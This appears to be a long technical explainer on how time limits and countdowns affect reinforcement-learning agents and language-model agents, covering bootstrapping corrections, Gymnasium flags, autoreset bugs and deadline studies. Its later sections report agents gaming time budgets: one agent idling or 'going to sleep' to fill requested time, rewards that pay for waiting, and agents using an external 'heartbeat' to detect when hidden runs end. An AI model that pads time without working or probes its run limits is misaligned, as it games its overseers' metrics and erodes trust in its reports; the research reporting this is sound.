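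The agent could have avoided this without a clock. Every episode starts with three steps left, so the agent only needed to walk if a goal was within three moves and stay put otherwise. Each move towards the goal uses one step and shortens the distance by one, so a goal within reach at the start stays within reach. The agent fails to learn this rule because its training targets mix cases with different amounts of time left.

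Pardo and colleagues note that methods which learn from complete returns instead of bootstrapping do not spread value to unreachable cells in this way. These methods still fail at the Last Moment problem, where the policy itself needs to know the time.

### Two corrections for two kinds of task

The value of 12.0 is wrong whether or not the limit belongs to the task, but the right correction depends on which it is.

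If the agent really has only T steps, it should receive the time remaining as an input. The value becomes v(s, T − t), where t is the number of steps taken so far. For a time-aware agent, the target is

- y = r, at any ending, including the time limit
- y = r + γv(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise.

If the time limit exists only to make training practical, reaching it truncates the episode, and the target at that step is still y = r + γv(s′). Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

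With bootstrapping at the time limit T, the value of the state at step t is the discounted reward up to T plus γ^(T−t) times the value of the state in which the episode stopped. The curiosity experiments of Burda and colleagues instead bootstrapped across the reset, using the value of the next episode's first state.

On the grid, the time-aware agent learned to stay put whenever it had too little time. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to walk to the larger goal from every cell. In a cell one move from the smaller goal and five from the larger one, the smaller goal is worth 19. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the larger goal is worth 43.1, so the agent walks to it. With a hidden limit, the larger goal appears to be worth only 6.9, which is why the uncorrected agent always went to the nearest goal.

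The wrong correction can make things worse. In the Last Moment problem, partial-episode bootstrapping values the trap as if it lasted forever, at −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Jumping is then valued at 1 − 99 = −98, even on the last step, where it should be worth 1.

Control theorists have long known that the best action can depend on the time left, and Harada made the same point about reinforcement learning in 1997. Pardo and colleagues found that later researchers, including the designers of popular benchmarks, had largely overlooked it.

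### What agents do with a clock

The Queue of Cars task shows how a time limit can change how much risk an agent should take. The agent drives behind a slow line of cars and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 probability of causing a collision, which ends the episode.

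When the car is one place from the exit, its chances of success are as follows, assuming the best choices afterwards:

| Steps left | Stays in the queue now | Overtakes now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The agent should overtake on the last step and wait when it has more time. Among agents trained with PPO, the time-aware version learned to adapt its choices to both time and distance. The standard version could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous actions for each position, and the mixture varied with the random seed.

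They also compared the two versions on 19 simulated control tasks, mostly walking and balancing, with 10 training runs each. The limit was 1,000 steps in all but one task. The versions differed only in one extra input, the time remaining, scaled from −1 to 1. Adding it improved performance and stability on several tasks, and the improvement was larger without discounting, where standard PPO often failed badly.

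The discount factor probably matters so much because it determines how many states look the same to the agent but have noticeably different values. If every step earns 1 and γ = 0.99, having 500 steps left is worth almost as much as 1,000, so the remaining time only makes a noticeable difference in the last few hundred steps. With γ = 1, the two states are worth 500 and 1,000, but a network without the remaining time as an input has to give both the same value. In a pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent's value estimate fell correctly as the limit approached, while the standard agent slowly learned a constant estimate.

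At γ = 0.99, standard PPO often kept up early in training and then stopped improving, for example on Walker2d and Humanoid. Pardo and colleagues explain that poor agents rarely reach the time limit because they fall over first. As agents improve, more of their episodes end at the limit, so the conflicting targets become more common.

In Hopper, a PPO agent given a clock learned to throw its one-legged robot forwards just before the 300-step time limit, when the fall would come too late to reduce its reward. Standard PPO, which had no clock, did not learn this leap. When trained without discounting, it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

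The leap is the right behaviour if only the distance at the deadline counts. A designer who wants a robot that keeps hopping should not give it this clock, or should at least not treat the deadline as the end of the task.

### Learning to hop for hours from short episodes

Short training episodes are useful even for tasks with no natural end, because frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations. Partial-episode bootstrapping lets the designer keep the resets without teaching the agent that the task ends at the time limit.

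Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and Walker2d agents on episodes of 300 steps and then tested them for up to a million steps. Agents trained with partial-episode bootstrapping did much better than standard PPO agents, even those trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. In the best-known result, a Hopper agent kept going for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The paper's introduction says the training episodes were 200 steps long, while the section on the experiment says 300. Either way, the test was more than 3,000 times as long as a training episode.

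"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" also introduces Infinite Cube Pusher, a task with no terminations. A ball earns 1 each time it pushes a cube to a target, and then a new target appears. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO. Standard PPO was rarely rewarded for leaving the cube in a good position for the next target, because its training episodes usually ended before it reached a second one.

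The correction needs a good value estimate for the state where the episode stopped. If every episode starts in the same place, the agent may never see what happens more than T steps away, so its estimate there is a guess. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting state. They say the correction also suits any other ending imposed from outside, such as stopping an episode early once the agent enters states it already knows well.

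When no usable value estimate exists yet, a designer can simply run episodes for longer. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, train a value network on complete returns before reinforcement learning begins. A return that stops at step T misses everything afterwards, so they continue each episode until the missing part is too small to matter. If rewards never exceed r_max in size and the designer accepts an error of τ, the required length is

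T_ext = T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ.

With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and τ = 1, this adds 459 steps and keeps the error to at most 1 on values that can reach 100. The extra steps are easy to collect in a simple simulator but hard to collect on a real robot.

### Old experience with the wrong ending

Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Hidden time limits harm learning more in these algorithms, because the buffer keeps endings that the current agent would no longer produce.

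Consider a maze in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, with a limit of 200 steps. Without discounting, a cell 40 moves from the goal has a value of −40. An untrained agent may wander for 200 steps and run out of time in that cell. If the algorithm treats the limit as a termination, the stored transition has a target of −1, the same as for a cell right next to the goal. A skilled agent reaches the goal long before step 200 and would never record such a transition, but the algorithm keeps drawing the old one from the replay buffer.

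Zhang and Sutton showed in 2017 that a large replay buffer could badly slow learning on a maze of this kind. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result over 30 training runs, then changed only the treatment of the time limit. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent learned much faster and the size of the buffer made almost no difference. Most of the slowdown had come from labelling the episode endings incorrectly.

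### Why agents without a clock often do well

Most published agents have no clock, and many of them work. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, as with the five-minute limit in many Atari experiments.
- The observation may contain other clues to the time. A robot that can see how far it has travelled can roughly tell how many steps it has taken.
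- The agent may seldom meet the same state at different times, so few targets conflict.
- A low discount factor makes the distant future, and therefore the limit, less important.

A network that remembers earlier observations can also keep track of time to some extent. Pardo and colleagues still prefer an explicit time input, which is simpler and makes the learned policy easier to diagnose.

When the time limit is hidden, a steadily rising score or distance counter is a rough clock, so removing it to prevent a shortcut may also remove the agent's only information about the time left. But if an explicit clock is added in a predictable task, the agent could learn an open-loop policy, which chooses actions from the time alone.

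### Two flags, two jobs

An algorithm can apply the right correction only if the software reports why an episode ended. Gymnasium does this with separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags. By default, its TimeLimit wrapper sets the "truncated" flag after a fixed number of steps, according to Towers and colleagues. If the limit is part of the task, the designer can add another wrapper, TimeAwareObservation, which adds the current time step to the observation, according to the Farama Foundation. The number of steps taken is enough if the time limit T never changes, but if T varies between episodes, the agent needs the number of steps remaining.

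The designer still has to decide which flag applies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example environment for controlling a communication network, where an empty battery terminates the episode and reaching the maximum number of steps truncates it.

When the Farama Foundation checked web tutorials in 2022, only one handled endings correctly. It used Google's TensorFlow Agents, whose environments return a discount factor instead of a "done" flag. The discount is zero at a termination, which removes the next state's value, and is unchanged at a truncation. The Gym developers rejected this design, partly because it too would have let faulty old code run unnoticed, and partly because they did not want a library of environments to prescribe part of the learning method.

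Algorithms that look several steps ahead need both flags, for different purposes. PPO usually estimates an advantage A_t, which measures how much better things went than the value network predicted. It works backwards through the recorded steps:

δ_t = r_t + γ(1 − terminated_t)v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλ(1 − ended_t)A_{t+1}

Here λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the estimate looks, and "ended" is 1 after either kind of ending. The first line removes the next state's value only at a termination. The second line stops the calculation at every ending, because the next recorded step belongs to a different episode. Using "terminated" in both lines would count results from a new episode towards actions in the old one.

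*rl-triton* also handles a third kind of boundary. Training software collects data in blocks of, say, 128 steps, and a block often stops in the middle of an episode. The episode has not ended, so neither flag is set, but the algorithm still has to bootstrap from the first state after the block.

### The observation that disappears at a reset

Even when the flags are correct, the algorithm may bootstrap from the wrong observation. Training software saves time by running many copies of an environment together and resetting each copy automatically when its episode ends, so the observation it returns may already belong to the next episode.

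*Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025), a guide for Gymnasium users, describes three ways to reset copies of an environment when an episode ends. In same-step mode, the environment resets immediately and returns the new episode's first observation, with the old episode's last observation placed in the side information. In next-step mode, the environment returns the last observation as usual, then uses the following step to reset, ignoring the agent's action. In disabled mode, the programmer resets each copy by hand.

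Suppose the last step before a truncation earns 1, the final state is worth 20 and the starting state is worth 60. With γ = 0.99, the possible targets are:

| Treatment of the truncation | Target |
|---|---|
| Bootstraps from the last observation | 20.8 |
| Treats it as a termination | 1 |
| Bootstraps from the new episode's first observation | 60.4 |

The last row shows an error that is easy to make in same-step mode. It treats a robot that is stumbling at the time limit as if it were starting fresh in an upright pose.

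Next-step mode avoids this error but creates another. The wasted step looks like a transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next, so the algorithm must leave it out of training. *The Value of Autoresetting* explains that some fast libraries accept this because next-step mode saves the other copies from waiting when resets are slow, as in Atari games and physics simulators. The modes use different numbers of steps per episode, so programmers have to write training code for a specific mode.

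Some software has discarded the last observation. A bug report titled *BraxAutoResetWrapper discards terminal observation, breaking correct value bootstrapping on truncation* describes this fault in Playground, a set of robot simulations. According to the report, learning algorithms built on Playground bootstrap from the reset state at every truncation, and the effects are worst in walking tasks, where the starting pose least resembles states late in the episode. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, tries to prevent this by returning separate flags and keeping the final observation in the side information. Gymnax, an earlier library with a similar design, has also separated the flags since version 1.0.

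Replay buffers need further care. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained simulated walking robots with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old data. PPO can compute the value of the final state once, because it discards the data after each update. In SAC, that number would go stale as the value network and policy change. The researchers therefore stored the final observation itself and recomputed its value whenever they reused the transition. Their target is

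y = r + γ(b + 1 − d)v(s̃),

where d is 1 at any ending, b is 1 only at a time limit, and s̃ is the state before the reset if time ran out. The bracket equals 0 after a fall and 1 otherwise.

SAC matched PPO's returns on seven robots, with the reward functions originally designed for PPO, after Sabatini and colleagues corrected for the time limit and changed the action limits, the initial policy and the number of steps in each target. They did not test the time-limit correction separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

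### How much the error costs

One participant in the GitHub discussion *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits* says that handling time limits properly does not usually change performance much but doubles the memory needed for observations.

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced errors into the data passed between an environment and a PPO trainer. In one test on Pendulum, a simple balancing task, they reported every time limit as a termination. This changed the final network weights in all three runs, but the learning curves looked normal. The runs passed a fixed threshold for improvement, and their final returns stayed within three standard deviations of the average for ten correct runs.

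When Gou and Lu replaced every final observation with zeros and bootstrapped from those, the final return fell outside the normal range in all three runs. At least on this task, using a wrong value at the cutoff changed the results more than omitting the value did.

These findings are compatible with the large gains in Hopper. Pendulum gives a reward at every step, and Gou and Lu warn that their result may not hold for long tasks, rare rewards or replay buffers. The tests also differ in what they can detect. Pardo and colleagues ran Hopper for up to a million steps, which revealed policies that had learned to maximize reward over only the next few hundred. An evaluation that stops at the training limit might not detect this problem.

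A normal learning curve is therefore weak evidence that the software handles episode endings correctly. Gou and Lu recommend recording each step in both the environment and the trainer, then comparing the records. In the three tasks where they tried this, it caught every fault they had introduced into the data. It added a median of 3 percent to training time on Pendulum.

They also found a real fault of this kind in Gymnasium 1.3, since fixed in version 1.4. In same-step mode, its episode statistics left out the first reward and first step of every episode except each environment's first. In a test where each episode lasted five steps and earned 15 points, the log showed four steps and 14 points for four of the six episodes. The fault didn't affect training, but anyone using these logs to compare two methods could have mistaken the error for a difference in performance.

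### Rewards that depend on a hidden step count

A step counter can also affect the reward directly. Suppose a maze gives a reward of

1 − 0.9n/N

for reaching the goal on step n, with a limit of N = 100 steps. An agent that arrives on step 10 earns 0.91, and one that arrives on step 90 earns 0.19. The last move can be identical in both cases, with the same state, action and next state. Without the step count, the reward appears random.

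Partial-episode bootstrapping cannot correct this, because the conflict is in r itself and not in the value added to it. The damage to the policy may still be small. If the agent is sure to reach the goal in k more steps and does not discount, its reward will be

(1 − 0.9n/N) − 0.9k/N.

The first part depends only on time already spent, and no action can change it. Each further step lowers the reward by 0.9/N at any point in the episode, so the shortest route is always best. The value estimates are noisy, but the ranking of the routes is correct.

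The step count matters more if the agent can fail. Suppose the agent is ten steps from the goal by a safe route, and a shortcut takes one step but succeeds only 90 percent of the time. At n = 0, the safe route earns 0.91 and the shortcut averages 0.9 × 0.991 = 0.89. At n = 80, the safe route earns 0.19 and the shortcut averages 0.9 × 0.271 = 0.24. The agent should therefore take the shortcut late in the episode but not early, and it needs a clock to know when to switch. A reward model that sees only images has a similar problem, because it can learn only the average reward for reaching the goal.

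A designer who only wants to encourage speed doesn't need a reward that depends on the hidden step count. They can give a constant reward of 1 at the goal and let the discount factor penalise delay, or apply a fixed penalty at each step.

### Putting clocks in the task itself

Some tasks have several deadlines, or rules about how long the agent should wait, which a single countdown to the end of the episode does not describe well. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) proposes timed reward machines, which make the clocks part of the task's definition.

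An ordinary reward machine has a small set of stages and moves to a new one when a specified event occurs, such as picking up a passenger. The reward depends on the current stage, so designers can reward a sequence of events that no single observation reveals. Roy and colleagues add clocks that count up. A transition between stages can reset a clock to zero or require it to be within a certain range. In their taxi example, the agent must pick up the passenger while clock y is at most 14, and the machine uses another clock to reward slow driving.

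The agent can also choose to wait before acting. In one example, two plans visit the same places in the same order and finish at the same time, but wait one step in different places. The penalty for waiting is 1 in one plan and 4 in the other. With γ = 0.9, their discounted returns are about 6.4 and 5.1.

Roy and colleagues restore the Markov property by giving the learning algorithm a state that combines the environment's state, the machine's stage and the reading of every clock. Two situations that differ only in the time then have separate values, as in the time-aware gridworld.

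Adding clocks makes the table of values larger. A clock could run forever, but all readings above the largest number in the rules have the same effect, so the algorithm can treat them as one. If that number is 14 and time is counted in whole numbers, each clock has 16 readings, from 0 to 14 plus "more than 14". Two clocks can multiply the number of states by up to 256. To learn faster, the algorithm also uses each experience to work out what would have happened with other clock readings and waiting times, which consistently raised returns in the experiments.

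## Visible countdowns and policies that follow the clock

A countdown shows an agent how much time is left before a deadline. In a game that always unfolds the same way, it also shows which point in the game the agent has reached. The agent needs the clock if the time left changes which action is best, as when a driver should overtake only on the last step. But if the best action depends on something else, such as an approaching enemy, an agent that follows the clock is using the time to predict when the enemy will appear instead of responding to the enemy itself.

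### When a memorised sequence is enough

Suppose every episode starts in the same state s₀ and the game is deterministic, so the next state is s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). A policy π that sees the state picks a₀ = π(s₀), which leads to s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), where it picks a₁ = π(s₁), and so on. These actions are the same in every episode, so an agent that plays back a₀, a₁, a₂, … by the clock visits the same states and earns the same return without observing any of them. A policy that chooses actions at random cannot beat the best fixed sequence, because at least one of the sequences it produces earns its average return or more. The best open-loop policy, which follows only the clock, is therefore as good as the best policy of any kind.

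Random events remove this guarantee. Suppose a game contains several independent events, each of which turns out the usual way with probability p and otherwise requires a different response. A memorised sequence prepared for the usual outcomes gets every response right with probability p^k, where k is the number of events:

| Probability of the usual outcome | 1 event | 10 events | 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
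| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The table applies if one wrong response loses the game. If each event is worth a separate point, the same sequence earns a share p of the points, however many events there are. A memorised sequence may therefore still score fairly well in a game with a little randomness.

Varying the starting state has a similar effect if it changes what the agent should do. If an episode is equally likely to begin in any of four states, and each needs a different first move, a fixed sequence of actions starts correctly at most a quarter of the time.

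Varying the time limit disrupts only policies that follow the time remaining. If an enemy always arrives on step 12, a countdown from 100 shows 88 then, and a countdown from 150 shows 138. A policy that jumps at 88 fails under the longer limit, but a policy that counts steps still jumps on time. An agent with memory can also calculate the step number by subtracting the current reading from the first one.

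### StarCraft without observations

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a popular benchmark for cooperating agents. It consists of 14 small battles in StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only the area around it, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy units.

In the paper *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether these battles require agents to observe anything. They trained policies with two standard algorithms, MAPPO (a version of PPO for teams) and QMIX (which learns a joint value for the team's actions). Ordinary policies received the usual observations plus the step number. Open-loop policies received only the step number and the agent's identity, so each unit could follow its own part of a shared script. Both kinds had access to the full state of the battle during training, but not when choosing actions.

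The open-loop policies won significantly less often overall, but the difference varied widely between maps:

| Result without observations | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO matched the ordinary policy | bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 2s3z |
| High win rates, but well below the ordinary policy | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| QMIX did well where MAPPO had not fully solved the map | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| Neither algorithm learned a good policy | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

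The open-loop approach failed completely on only four maps. One was corridor, where six units must block a narrow passage against 24 attackers. On most other maps, a team could win at least some battles by repeating a nearly fixed sequence of actions. The clock is therefore enough to win some battles on those maps, but this doesn't show that ordinary agents rely on it.

Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict QMIX's learned values from the step number alone. The typical error was 5 to 10 percent of the average value for most of the episode and peaked at about 15 percent. This is weaker evidence than the win rates. The value of a battle changes as the battle goes on, so the step number can predict it well even if the best action depends on where the enemies are.

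The redesigned benchmark, SMACv2, draws each team's unit types at random and varies their starting positions. In some battles the teams start in mirrored positions, and in others the enemies surround the agents. Units also have more realistic sight and attack ranges, which makes the types differ more. An open-loop version of MAPPO could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps, even where ordinary MAPPO and QMIX won often. Hiding the observations also increased the error in predicting QMIX's values. Relative to the average value, the error rose by at least 0.12 on every SMACv2 map tested, compared with at most 0.07 on the original maps.

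### Holding the clock constant

A designer who gives an agent a clock can check for a memorised sequence by freezing the clock after training. RL Baselines3 Zoo, a collection of training scripts, supports this through a tool called TimeFeatureWrapper, which RL Baselines3 Zoo's *Source code for rl_zoo3.wrappers* now imports from a companion library. In SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature*, the wrapper adds one number to the observation:

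time feature = 1 − (steps taken)/(maximum steps).

It falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the limit. In test mode it stays constant, to reveal whether the agent has overfitted to it by learning a fixed sequence of actions. The description in the code gives the constant as zero, but the code sets it to 1. The choice matters, because 1 means the episode has just begun and 0 means time is up. The two settings should affect agents differently:

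| What the agent learned | Clock fixed at 1 | Clock fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised sequence | Repeats its opening action | Repeats its final action |
| To hop by balance and dive at the deadline | Hops, but never dives | May dive immediately |
| To ignore the clock | No change | No change |

A lower score in test mode does not prove memorisation. In the Last Moment problem, where the agent should wait and then jump on the final step, a perfect time-aware agent earns 1 normally and 0 with the clock fixed at 1, because it keeps waiting. The test is easier to interpret in tasks where the time left does not affect the best action.

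The wrapper shows time as a fraction of the limit, not as a number of steps. A reading of 0.5 means 50 steps are left under a limit of 100 and 500 are left under a limit of 1,000, so an agent trained with several limits may need to know which one applies. Neither this wrapper nor the equivalent in Gymnasium works with images, so an agent that plays from the screen must get the time from the display.

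### A clock in the reward

In Super Mario Bros., the player has to finish each stage before a displayed countdown runs out. A version of the game for reinforcement learning, described in gym-super-mario-bros' *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, includes this clock in the reward:

r = v + c + d.

Here v is the distance Mario moves to the right, c is the change in the clock, and d is −15 if Mario dies and 0 otherwise. The software limits their sum to between −15 and 15. Each tick is meant to subtract a point so that the agent does not stand still. The documentation describes this penalty, but its formula for c has the wrong sign. It subtracts the new reading from the old, which gives +1 when the clock falls from 400 to 399.

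The changing digits reveal the time penalty c, but not the progress term v or the death penalty d. A reward model that learned only from the clock would assign a small penalty to time and miss the purpose of the game. An episode ends when Mario clears the stage, dies or runs out of time, according to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning toolkit. An agent trained on the time penalty alone would therefore have a reason to die quickly. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Supermario* reports the time penalty separately from progress and deaths, so a researcher could check which of these a reward model has learned.

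A policy can use the countdown to decide when a risky jump is worthwhile. It can also use the countdown to predict what comes next, as the Sonic policies may have done. One version of the environment picks a random stage after each death, so the same timer reading can occur in any of 32 stages and no longer identifies the situation by itself.

### How language models read a clock

A language-model agent has no internal clock, so it has to infer how much time has passed from timestamps, a timer tool or the amount of text so far. These cues usually agree, which makes it hard to tell which one the agent is using.

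In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked six models to judge which of two answers had taken longer to generate. When the timestamps agreed with the lengths of the answers, every model was right at least 76 percent of the time. The researchers then changed the timestamps so that the longer answer had taken less time, and also displayed the true token counts. The two smallest models gave the answer that matched the timestamps only 13 and 16 percent of the time, and two larger models did so 40 and 49 percent of the time. Two models trained to reason at length before answering did so 94 and 99 percent of the time. The weaker models had apparently judged by the lengths of the answers, which gave the right result only when they agreed with the timestamps.

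### Negotiating against a deadline

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether a countdown changes what agents do. Two copies of a model negotiated the terms of a job offer with a limit of four, five or six minutes. For each message, the simulation deducted the time a person would take to say it. Some pairs were told the limit only at the start, while others also saw the time remaining at every turn.

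With OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4 percent to 32 percent, over 300 negotiations per condition. The agents made offers of almost the same value in both conditions but accepted them more readily with the countdown. They could negotiate well enough when the limit was five to nine turns instead of a length of time, reaching a deal in 98 to 100 percent of negotiations.

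The countdown was useful for the task here, because an agent should accept a decent offer when time is short. But the agents may not have needed the numbers. They made even more deals when the countdown was replaced with an instruction at every turn to act with urgency. That instruction contained no information about the time, so an agent that responds to it will hurry even when it has time to wait.

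Sehgal and colleagues also tried repeating the original limit at every turn and telling agents to estimate the remaining time themselves. The table gives the change in the deal rate, in percentage points, compared with agents in the same batch that learned the limit only once:

| Model | Limit repeated | Own estimate | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +12 | +27 to +28 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 | +34 | +21 to +22 |
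| GPT-5-mini | −3 | −2 | +9 to +19 |

The countdown helped all three models, and for two of them it was the most useful of these cues. But a small model, Qwen3-8B, closed about 31 percent of deals with or without a countdown when its reasoning mode was off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none in either condition, so its results are weak evidence about how it uses time.

### Working for as long as asked

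Newer agents can follow a clock closely without using the time well. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks, including programming, research and difficult exam questions. They told the agents to work on each task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and to complete it as well as possible. The agents could check the time, but nothing stopped them when the period ended.

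| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long it was asked to take. Astra matched the requested time far better, but often had nothing left to do. The researchers reviewed 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks other than exam questions. In 11, Astra was still doing productive work near the end; in 24, it was rechecking earlier work; and in 14, it had explicitly gone to sleep after appearing to finish. On one exam question, Fable was asked to take 75 seconds, found its answer after about 20, and then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

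An agent that sleeps takes the hour it was asked to take but doesn't use it for the task. Rechecking may be useful, so the sleeping runs are the clearest cases of an agent following the clock instead of the task. Extra time seldom improved any agent's result. The longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest, but scores rose on only 23 to 25 percent of tasks. Still, stopping early sometimes lowered scores. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to work for 60.

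The researchers also asked agents how long their finished runs had taken on 23 of the tasks. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the full record, and by 5.38 after the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues. The other two agents were off by a factor of about 2.6 without these cues. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions.

An agent may still be able to track time when its time limit is hidden. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

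### Estimating the budget that remains

An agent with a limited budget also needs to know how much more of it the task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models on four kinds of task without enforcing a budget. They then replayed each run, stopping at every turn to show the model how much it had used. Each time, they asked it to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to say that the task was impossible within the budget.

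On every kind of task, all five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Success at a task did not reliably predict accurate estimates. On a web-search task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8 versus 71.1 percent), but Sonnet's estimated ranges contained the true amount 36.5 percent of the time and Opus's only 23.1 percent.

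One comparison shows how much the models used beyond the running total. In a simulated warehouse with a fixed number of turns T, the researchers calculated

remaining cost = (cost so far/turns so far) × T − cost so far.

If an agent has spent $300 in three of 12 turns, the formula predicts that it will spend another $900. The formula uses only the clock and the amount spent, with no information about the warehouse. The models usually predicted storage use better than the formula, especially early in a run, so they had used information about the task. The formula was often just as good at predicting spending.

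The estimates could not affect the recorded runs, but using them to stop whenever a model labeled a task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Rewarding answers that fit the budget

An agent may ignore a deadline if taking longer never reduced its reward in training. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) demonstrated this with a simple learner that saw how urgent and difficult a task was, then chose one of five levels of deliberation. Higher levels were slower but more accurate. After training in which deliberation took no time, the learner chose the slowest level in 93.6 percent of cases and missed 79.0 percent of deadlines once deliberation took time. A second learner, which also saw the urgency but was trained with deliberation taking time, missed no deadlines and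 had a success rate of 46.7 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for the first.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems with budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. One version earned a reward of 1 for any correct answer. The other earned it only if the answer was correct and within the budget. Both had a limit of 8,000 tokens in training and a much higher one in testing. "Budgeted success" is the share of answers that were correct and within the budget:

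| Budget | Budgeted success, correctness reward | Budgeted success, budgeted reward | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, budgeted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.284 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.765 |
| 2,000 | 0.557 | 0.691 | 0.772 | 0.691 |
| 4,000 | 0.696 | 0.755 | 0.794 | 0.763 |
| 8,000 | 0.795 | 0.783 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

The budgeted reward made a large difference at 1,000 tokens, but the small gap at 8,000 is within the margin of error. The reward lowered accuracy at every budget, by 2 to 8 percentage points.

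The model used the task's budget because the reward depended on it, but it had no running countdown. Each budget came with a fixed sentence, such as "Now time is urgent, please give me an answer immediately." The model responded to these sentences, writing two to three times as much for the largest budget as for the smallest. However, much of the improvement may come from shorter answers. Even with 8,000 tokens available, the model averaged at most about 1,400, while the model with the correctness reward averaged about 1,900 under the tightest budget. The tests used the same four sentences as the training, so they do not show whether the model would follow a budget worded differently.

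Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, gave a model a real timer and a different incentive. A late answer earned nothing, and a correct answer on time earned a bonus for using more of the allotted time:

bonus = λ sin(πt/2T),

where t is the time used, T is the limit and λ sets the size of the bonus. A correct answer halfway through earns 0.71λ, and the same answer at the deadline earns λ. The formula does not distinguish reasoning from waiting, so an agent that solves a problem early can earn more by letting the clock run. The trained model did not always do this. In one example, it had 5.31 seconds for a geometry problem, checked the timer twice and finished after 1.36.

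The training improved punctuality more than accuracy. Given three quarters of its usual time, the original Qwen3-8B finished 30.0 percent of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, on time. This rose to 46.7 percent after training on examples of timed solutions and to 53.3 percent after reinforcement learning with the bonus. The share of correct answers rose only from 26.7 to 33.3 percent across both stages. On the easier MATH problems, the model finished 56 percent on time after training on the examples, and reinforcement learning did not increase that share.

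Whether using the full budget is worthwhile depends on the task. Ma and colleagues found that extra time clearly raised scores in text adventure games, where an agent gains points by exploring. It made little difference when the agent wrote machine-learning code, because the first few attempts often determined the final result.

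## Length limits in reinforcement learning for language models

Language models also train under length limits that are not intended as part of the task. To save time and memory, the training software cuts off any answer that reaches a fixed number of tokens, the word pieces in which a model writes. An answer cut off halfway usually contains no result to check, so it receives no reward, even if its reasoning was good. The model can then increase its reward just by writing shorter answers.

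### Comparing answers to the same question

Much of this training uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a whole-number solution or programming tasks with tests. In a popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16. The program gives each answer a reward R_i, and the algorithm computes an advantage from the group:

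A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group average replaces the value network that PPO needs. But because all the tokens share one advantage, a penalty for hitting the length limit also applies to the sound early steps.

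*DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 and 0. Both scales produce the same advantages, because the advantage formula subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Giving 0 to wrong and cut-off answers is therefore no milder than giving them −1.

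### Eight answers to one question

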